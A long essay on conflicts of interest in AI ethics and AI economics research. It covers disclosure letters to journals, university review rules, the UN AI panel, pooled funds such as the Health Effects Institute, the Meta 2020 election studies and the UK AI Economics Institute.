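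Other disciplines started from a similar position. An article from the American Association of University Professors cites a 2001 finding that only 16% of general science and medical journals had conflict-of-interest policies. The article credits journals, more than universities, with getting scientists to disclose their interests publicly.

The letter asks authors to disclose any conflict, financial or not, that "would reasonably appear to relate to their research", according to the extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026). The examples include jobs, paid and unpaid consulting, grants, investments, free access to data or models, past affiliations, and close relationships with company employees. An unpaid adviser to Anthropic would clearly have to disclose the role under the letter's terms, but this is less certain under the American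 Economic Association's policy.

An early comment on behalf of the *Journal of Philosophy* said that its editors had received the letter and would consider it before the journal reopened for submissions in August.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties of his own, signed the letter but worried about the burden. He asked whether speakers would have to declare travel that a conference had paid for, and said he couldn't work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. O'Connor replied that typical policies cover travel gifts, and Callender pointed out that drug companies used to win over doctors with trips to the Bahamas and Paris. Lin answered that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy. A journal could settle most of this by asking only about recent trips paid for by a company with a stake in the paper.

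The letter is about authors, but Lin also asked whether the rules should cover reviewers and editors, who have more power over what a journal publishes. A reviewer who consults for OpenAI could recommend rejecting a paper that criticises the company, and readers might never know the paper existed.

### Whether disclosure helps when readers can check the argument

Disclosing funding seems less important for a philosophical argument than for an experiment. Funding from Anthropic doesn't make an argument unsound, and readers can examine the premises and decide whether the conclusion follows. With an experiment, they can't see whether the scientist dropped inconvenient data.

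Victor Kumar (2026) concludes in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* that this objection is misleading. A philosopher also makes choices that readers can't see, such as which questions to leave out and which objections to dismiss in a sentence. Suppose OpenAI funds a paper arguing that life without work can be meaningful. Every step might be valid, but the paper could still discuss boredom at length and barely mention who would pay people's rent. Readers who know about the grant have a reason to look for omissions.

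Many arguments in AI ethics also rest on facts that most readers can't check, such as how often a model deceives its users. A philosopher who takes such a fact from a company's report depends on the company much as an economist who uses its data does.

Kumar supports mandatory disclosure but thinks the letter goes too far in asking about close relationships, requiring disclosures for papers already published, and including retraction as a penalty. He is right about retraction in most cases, because a correction would tell readers about the tie without removing a sound paper from the record.

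His larger complaint is that the letter addresses the wrong bias. He writes that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is already critical of AI, that critical papers are easier to publish, and that academics have their own grievances, such as students submitting AI-written essays. He thinks a few company-funded enthusiasts make the literature slightly less one-sided. He also argues that the Mellon Foundation, which has prioritised social justice in all its grants since 2020, shapes the humanities far more than Google does.

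Callender replied that a small number of funded voices can still matter. Public and charitable sources paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer, yet the minority of studies funded by the tobacco industry did great harm. A handful of scientists similarly had a large effect on climate change denial. Counting papers is a poor way to measure influence, because legislators may hear from one industry-funded expert and none of the hundred critics. These examples don't show that AI companies are using philosophers in this way.

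Kumar's point about Mellon is a reason for wider disclosure, and he says the letter recommends disclosing all external funding. He discloses support from the John Templeton Foundation and a research consortium at the end of his essay, and he says he has taken no money from the AI industry.

Critics also fear that disclosure rules might lead to stricter measures. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but asked whether journals would later refuse industry-funded papers. Callender answered that the organisers were "just advocating for transparency, not disassociation", though he personally thinks disassociation is right in special cases such as tobacco. Kumar isn't reassured, because the letter's last paragraph invites journals to consider doing more than requiring disclosure. He argues that someone who truly believed AI companies were like cigarette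 makers would not be satisfied with a disclosure note at the end of a paper.

### How universities review outside income

Journals tell readers about a conflict once the research is finished. Universities can act earlier, because they employ the researcher and usually sign the contracts. Details vary, but at a large American university the process generally runs like this:

1. A professor reports outside jobs, income and shares, usually once a year and again when something changes. Many universities also limit consulting to about one day a week.
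2. An administrator compares the report with the subjects of the professor's research.
3. If the two overlap, a committee or designated official decides whether the interest could significantly affect the research.
4. The university writes a management plan. It might require the professor to disclose the tie in every paper, let a colleague without ties oversee the analysis, or sell the shares.
5. Someone checks each year that the professor is following the plan.

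Management plans can also protect students. A doctoral student whose supervisor part-owns an AI company may find it hard to refuse work that helps the company, so a plan can give the student a second supervisor.

Federal rules set minimum disclosure requirements for research funded by the National Institutes of Health and other US public health agencies. Researchers must report an interest in a publicly traded company if their pay from it over the past 12 months plus the current value of their shares in it exceeds $5,000. The rule counts each company separately, so a professor with $4,000 in fees from Microsoft and $2,000 of Microsoft shares is over the limit, but would not be if the shares were in Google.

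For a company whose shares don't trade publicly, the limit for pay is also $5,000, but shares or options of any value count. The rule also covers company-paid travel, which already answers Lin's question for many medical researchers. If the university finds a conflict involving a senior researcher, it must publish the details or supply them within five business days to anyone who asks.

Most research on AI safety or on AI and jobs has no health funding, so this rule doesn't apply to it. Some universities apply similar limits to everyone, but outsiders often can't see the reports or the management plans. A reader of a paper on ChatGPT may therefore know less about its author's finances than a university administrator does.

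University conflict-of-interest review only partly covers professors on leave. A university may still ask them for annual reports, but when an economist writes a paper as a Google employee, the university has no contract to inspect. If the economist still holds Google shares after returning, the university has to review them as an outside interest.

### Research contracts, gifts and credits

Universities handle company money differently depending on whether it pays for agreed work. If a company sponsors a specific project, the university's sponsored-research office negotiates the contract. These offices commonly refuse to let a sponsor veto publication, but they often accept a delay of 30 to 60 days so that the sponsor can check the paper for confidential information or file a patent application.

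American universities have a legal as well as a principled reason to refuse companies a veto over publication. Export-control law largely exempts fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. A university that granted such a veto could lose the exemption, and might then need a government licence before some foreign students could work on the project.

This protection works only if the office sees the agreement. An economist who personally signs a company's data contract, with a clause as broad as OpenAI's check for "appropriate context", might accept terms that the university's lawyers would have struck out.

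Universities usually handle gifts through their fundraising offices. Because the donor isn't buying a particular piece of work, there may be no research contract to review. The money belongs to the university, so professors have no personal income from it to report. A centre that receives a gift may still have a conflict of interest if it hopes for another.

USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics* (2025) describes Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings's $50 million gift to Bowdoin College for research and teaching on AI. Hastings joined Anthropic's board about two months after the college announced the gift. He attended Bowdoin, and the gift may have had nothing to do with Anthropic. A Bowdoin philosopher paid from the gift could truthfully report no income from any AI company, though readers of their work on Claude might want to know about the donor.

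Computing credits can go unreported for similar reasons. A researcher can apply for them online and accept the terms with a click. The credits pay for experiments and don't go to the researcher personally, so a disclosure form limited to income and shares won't cover them.

Callender says the University of California allows its researchers to take tobacco money, but doing so triggers a special review. None of the universities discussed here is known to apply such a review to money from AI companies.

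### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The United Nations faced the same problems when it recruited scientists for a 40-member panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. An earlier draft of the resolution creating the panel only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest (United Nations, 2025). The final text, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), requires full disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's three-year term.

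The Assembly didn't specify who would judge the disclosures or whether the public could read them. It excluded UN employees from the panel but not employees of technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the members. In all, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

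Criticism grew after the panel issued a preliminary report in the summer of 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that it contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. The article disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

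On 25 September, *Byline Times* reported that the panel, which it called "supposedly independent", had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing (Ahmed, 2026). The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*.

In its acknowledgement, the UN did not admit that anyone slanted the report. Ties through donors are hard to avoid in this field because early Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund AI safety research, so a scientist can depend on one of them without ever dealing with Anthropic. Such a tie is usually weaker than a salary from Google or Microsoft. But the salaries had been public since February, while readers of the panel's report had no declarations that would reveal a donor.

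Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. For the AI panel, Tucker and colleagues favour publishing individual declarations and having a committee that can require members to step aside.

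The AI panel has to design its own system for handling conflicts of interest, whereas at the climate body all member governments together approve the policy. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, explains that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and left its procedures to its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs and vice-chairs will therefore be subject to the conflict-of-interest rules they write.

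Declarations wouldn't deal with the panel's reliance on companies' own evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, traces the report's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's programme for the model. Anyone can check this example against the report's references.

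## Arrangements that keep funders away from the research

Disclosing a conflict of interest informs readers but doesn't remove the conflict. An economist who reports her OpenAI grant and data agreement still has both, and OpenAI has as much power over her work as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media research with industry ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. Full disclosure of those ties wouldn't have produced the missing studies. They also found undisclosed ties among journals' reviewers and academic editors, whom rules for authors don't cover.

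Other arrangements try to reduce the company's influence itself, by limiting its power over the question, the data, publication or the researcher's career.

### Pooled funds and the Health Effects Institute

A company that awards its own grants can decide what scholars study based on its publicity needs. Barrios and colleagues cite internal Shell emails, which came out in a congressional investigation, about the company's funding of a laboratory at Imperial College London. The funding was part of a "Global Methane Communications Plan", which Shell's general manager for gas advocacy oversaw.

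A pooled fund can take the choice of projects away from the company. The best-tested model is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set up in 1980 to study air pollution. The EPA and the vehicle makers have typically each paid half of its core budget. Each had reason to doubt research the other paid for, so both gained from an institute that neither controlled.

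The institute separates choosing studies from reviewing them, two jobs that many funders combine. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the finished reports and writes commentaries. The institute publishes the reports and commentaries whether or not the results suit its sponsors.

The institute's hardest test came in the late 1990s. Two American studies, one of more than 8,000 adults in six cities and the other of more than 500,000 people, had linked long-term exposure to fine particles in the air to earlier death. The EPA relied on them when it set stricter limits in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The institute, using money that came partly from vehicle makers, commissioned an outside team to reanalyse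 the data without making them public. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which made stricter pollution rules easier to defend.

The institute has also published corrections that favoured industry. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins found that a default setting in statistical software had exaggerated their estimate of the deaths that follow short-term rises in pollution. The institute published the lower estimates the next year.

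Pooling money isn't enough if the companies can still bypass the reviewers. Three cigarette makers founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed many of its proposals, but tobacco executives approved others directly. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero reported in 1996 that the projects executives had approved were more likely to support the industry's position than those the scientists had reviewed.

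AI safety research already has pooled funds, some more independent of the companies than others, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each run their own programmes for economists. A joint fund on the Boston model could pay for a study of market concentration even if none of the companies wanted to know the answer.

Researchers paid by such a fund would often still need data from the companies. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that academics who study other industries can often generate their own. A scientist can put a pollution monitor on a roof, but an economist can't see which accounting firms use ChatGPT unless OpenAI or the firms help. Companies that joined the fund would have to contribute data as well as money, and let the fund's committee decide which researchers could use the data.

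Removing a company's funding may do little to reduce its influence if researchers still depend on its data. Barrios and colleagues describe an academic who had finished a paid study for Uber and then asked for data for an unpaid, independent one. In leaked messages, executives worried about losing "editorial control". A senior employee reassured them that the risk was low, partly because "we also decide what data we share with him".

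Companies might also give less to a fund they can't steer. Vehicle makers had good reason to pay for credible evidence, because the EPA was going to regulate exhaust anyway. Most AI risk management is still voluntary, so AI companies have less to gain from paying for research they don't control.

Stephen Casper told Tiku he would be open to AI company money through a third party, but he has vowed never to work for a big technology company. The third party would reduce companies' influence over his research questions, and the vow would reduce their influence over his career. But the third party has to choose which research to fund. If Anthropic gave a charity money for one specified project, Anthropic's role would be just as large, but harder to see because the charity's name would be on the grant. The vow is also easier for a Harvard professor than for a doctoral student who needs a job.

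### The Meta election studies

In 2020, Meta and a group of outside academics agreed to use the company's data to study independently how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) sets out the terms. The academics took no pay. The team registered its analysis plan before the data were available, and the lead academics had the final say over the plan and the text. Meta could not block any result, though its researchers were co-authors.

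In an experiment that no university could have run without Meta, the team spent three months from 24 September 2020 reducing how much some Facebook users saw from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics. Such content fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for users whose feeds were unchanged. Among the 23,377 participants, the change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility between supporters of the two parties and belief in false claims. The estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

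Meta also paid for the research and kept the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it, but they couldn't analyse individual users' records on their own computers. Academics who work with social media companies often get that access by becoming temporary employees. This group gave up some control over the data by refusing to do so, because it wanted no financial tie to Meta. Several members had earlier ties, such as travel to Meta events at the company's expense.

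The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He watched about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. Wagner published his verdict in *Science*, and Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner wrote that the academics had been independent, but that it was "independence by permission from Meta". He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't think the project should be a model for others.

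Meta limited which questions the academics could study. They could switch off a user's account or put the feed in date order, because Facebook could already do both. Some wanted to invent new features and test whether these would reduce polarisation or improve people's beliefs, but Meta wouldn't allow it.

The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. One team asked for network data, which shows who follows whom, but Meta refused to provide it for individual users. After *Science* accepted the paper, an academic said it was a pity they hadn't had such data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data, and that another of the project's papers was using a different kind of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. But former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully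 and were unlikely to volunteer more.

The order of publication also suited Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, and they told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The first four papers led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. There was also an innocent reason to start with experiments, which are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. The academics agreed to the order, but Wagner advises future teams to be wary when a company guides the timetable.

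The academics also could not control what Meta said about their work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed that the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms don't cause harmful polarisation on their own. Wagner thought parts of the statement went beyond the findings, and *Science* also objected to it. The academics did stop Meta from releasing the statement before the papers came out.

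To stay independent, the researchers worked unpaid and had to find university money for assistants and a separate public relations team, which researchers in poorer countries could rarely do. The first papers took three years, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six by December 2024, out of about 17 planned. An AI model can be obsolete long before research this slow is published.

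A plan registered in advance can still be a poor one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments lasting a few weeks can miss harms that build up over years. They also criticise the statistical thresholds. In one of the election studies, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 1.5%, below the usual 5% threshold for significance, but it rose to 7.6% after the team adjusted for the number of outcomes it had tested. Meta's researchers had earlier used a lenient 10% threshold when reporting benefits to users' wellbeing.

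The adjustment was sound, because a team that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance. The stronger complaint is that Meta held its research on benefits and the partnership's research on harms to different statistical standards, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Facebook's emergency changes

A later dispute exposed a gap in the project's rules. One of the first papers, by Andrew Guess and colleagues, compared Facebook's usual feed with a feed in date order. The usual feed had 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources, so Facebook's algorithm appeared to protect users from misinformation.

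Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the usual feed was not typical at the time, because Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some of them intended to make unreliable news less visible. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes. Using a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the changes could have had an effect.

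As a rough calculation, if users of the date-ordered feed saw 100 untrustworthy items, users of the algorithmic feed saw about 59. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. If the changes took effect only on 3 November, 40 days into the experiment, the gap would have been about 32%. Facebook's normal algorithm would still have done better than date order, but by less than the paper suggested.

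These figures are only illustrative. The two studies measured untrustworthiness differently, and the calculation assumes that the changes didn't affect the date-ordered feed. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that their dates don't match the experiment's exactly and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

The original researchers replied that they had compared date order with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They stood by their overall conclusions. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta said it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. The press had also covered the planned measures, including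 in an October 2020 *Wall Street Journal* report mentioned in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

So the problem could arise without anyone hiding anything. The academics had registered their plan, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its product, and the public still doesn't know the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could deliberately improve its algorithm while researchers were studying it, though they don't show that Meta did so.

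AI companies also update their products often, so a three-month study of ChatGPT could easily span several changes. A data agreement could require the company to give researchers a dated list of those changes before they publish.

Outsiders found the problem because they had their own data. Bagchi and colleagues got their dataset under an agreement with Meta, which neither funded nor reviewed their work. Facebook hasn't updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to check a similar study today.

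### A public institute

A government can collect data that no single company controls. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced a research body that the Treasury and the science and technology department run jointly. Simon Johnson of MIT, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, chairs it. The Institute will do its own research and commission outside research.

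AI companies don't set the AI Economics Institute's research questions. The questions in its prospectus include how AI affects market concentration and the division of income between workers and owners. Anthropic's research fund left market concentration out of its priorities.

The Institute's greatest advantage may be its access to public records. It plans to work with the tax authority and the national statistics office on what data they could provide. Tax records show who is on a company's payroll and how much each person earns, and no AI company can withhold them. But these records don't show which employers use AI, so the Institute also needs information from businesses.

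Under the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), 37 organisations, including HSBC, BT and Rolls-Royce, committed to sharing aggregated data on their use of AI, which may include how they are redesigning work around it. Pamela Mishkin considers this kind of evidence a better guide to coming job losses than records of chatbot use. But the agreement is weak, because "firms remain in control of what they choose to provide". An employer that has replaced half its call centre with AI could report only on its training courses. The signatories agreed to review progress after six months, in December 2026.

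Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate statement with the government, promising to collaborate closely and share insights about AI use in Britain, partly by building on data they had already published. They didn't promise to hand over confidential usage records. The Institute wants access to these records and hopes to link them to public ones, but it can't yet compel anyone to supply them.

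Another weakness is that the Institute will publish "selected analysis" where it supports open debate, so ministers or officials could hold back the rest. A government that has promised growth from AI has its own reason to prefer favourable findings, much as central banks have reason to prefer evidence that their policies work. Requiring the Institute to publish everything it commissions, as the Health Effects Institute does, would largely solve this.

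### Commitments in advance

A company can also limit its own freedom to hide bad news. Peter McCrory told Keynes that this was why Anthropic decided to publish in advance its method for measuring labour market disruption.

A company might promise to publish, every three months, the gap in unemployment between workers whose jobs AI could do and everyone else. If the gap then grew from one percentage point to four, people would notice a missing report or a switch to a more flattering measure. If the company had promised a method but no dates, it could delay the report without breaking its promise.

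A company's promise to publish a figure works best when outsiders can calculate the figure too. An economist at another university can publish it if the company doesn't, as long as the method uses only official employment statistics and data that anyone can download. If the method requires confidential records, readers depend on the company to keep its promise.

The company also still chooses the measure. An unemployment gap would miss workers who kept their jobs but had lower pay or closer monitoring, so a company could keep its promise and still overlook much of the harm. Asking outside economists and trade unions to help choose the measures would reduce this problem at little cost.

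### Stricter rules for journals

Barrios and colleagues want journals and universities to put pressure on companies through the researchers who use their data. They make three main proposals.

Barrios and colleagues' first recommendation is that journals require authors to publish their data agreements, except perhaps the payment terms. Readers could then see whether OpenAI only checked a paper for private information or also had power over its conclusions. Barrios and colleagues argue that the rule would also strengthen researchers' bargaining position, because an economist could tell a company that no good journal would take the paper if the contract stayed secret.

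This would affect a lot of research. About 21% of the *American Economic Review* papers they examined used gated data, or roughly 118 papers in five years. Not all of these involved companies, and many of the agreements are probably routine. The change would mostly add legal work, though researchers would also lose any data whose owner refused to publish the terms. That loss and the extra work seem acceptable, since readers have good reason to worry about conditions a company won't let them see.

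Under the second, stricter proposal, journals would refuse any paper whose data provider had a right to review it for reasons other than confidentiality. OpenAI's published terms for economists would fail this rule because its review goes well beyond privacy. Under the rule, OpenAI could still check for privacy problems and offer comments on accuracy that the author was free to ignore.

The rule would have put at most about 25 of the *American Economic Review* papers at risk, because only 4.5% reported an explicit right to review, and some of those reviews may have covered only confidentiality. But the losses could include important work. A strict reading of the rule might have excluded the Meta studies, because Meta could object on legal as well as privacy grounds. Barrios and colleagues themselves cite two of those studies as examples of what private data can add.

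If only one journal adopted the rule, authors would send their papers elsewhere and companies would have no reason to change their contracts. If all the leading journals adopted it, a company that wanted the prestige of academic publication would have to give up its broader review rights. Some companies would probably stop sharing data instead, especially if they could get enough attention by publishing on their own websites. Keynes reported in August that it was still unclear how complicated the laboratories' approval process for joint research would be, so journals may have a chance to influence the process while it is still being worked out.

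Their last proposal is that promotion committees, courts and literature reviews should give conflicted papers less weight. They argue that a researcher who accepts a company's terms gets the data, the publication and the promotion, while the resulting distrust falls partly on colleagues who have no conflicts. Giving the researcher's paper less weight would make the researcher bear more of the consequences.

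A fixed penalty for company ties is the least convincing of the three. The estimated discount is too uncertain to justify one. Journals also rarely catch authors who hide a tie, so a penalty would fall mainly on those who disclose, and give an assistant professor a new reason not to. A committee would do better to ask whether anyone independent has been able to check the result, which would reward open data without penalising every company tie.

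Barrios and colleagues didn't weigh these costs against the benefits, and they write that they don't know how much contact with industry would be best for society.

### Waiting before taking a job

None of these arrangements does much to keep researchers from being influenced by the hope of a job at one of the few leading AI companies. A funder or university could require researchers to wait before joining a company they had studied.

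The survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that a waiting period would help, but only partly. Respondents valued a paper on executive pay 47% less if the author was seeking a seat on a corporate board, and 34% less if the author joined a board two years after publication. A waiting period would also have a drawback, because the hope of a job in industry can make people more careful, as it did for Moody's analysts. Two years is also a long time in AI, and some good researchers would decline the grant rather than rule out industry jobs for that long.

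The table compares how far each arrangement reduces a company's influence at the four points.

| Arrangement | Choice of question | Control of data | Control of publication | Future jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure alone | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Pooled fund with independent selection | Removed | Remains, unless members must share data | Removed, unless the study needs a company's data | Remains |
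| Meta election studies | Reduced, but Meta ruled out testing new features | Remains | Mostly removed, apart from privacy and legal checks | Remains |
| UK AI Economics Institute | Passes to the government | Removed for public records, remains for company data | Passes to the government | Remains |
| Company's advance commitment | Remains | Remains, unless the data are public | Reduced, if the company promises dates | Remains |
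| Published data agreements | Remains | Becomes visible to readers | Becomes visible to readers | Remains |
| Refusal of papers with broad review rights | Remains | Remains | Removed in journals that adopt the rule | Remains |
| Discount in promotion | Remains, with less reward for accepting it | Remains, with less reward for accepting it | Remains, with less reward for accepting it | Remains |
| Waiting period before joining a funder | Remains | Remains | Remains | Reduced |
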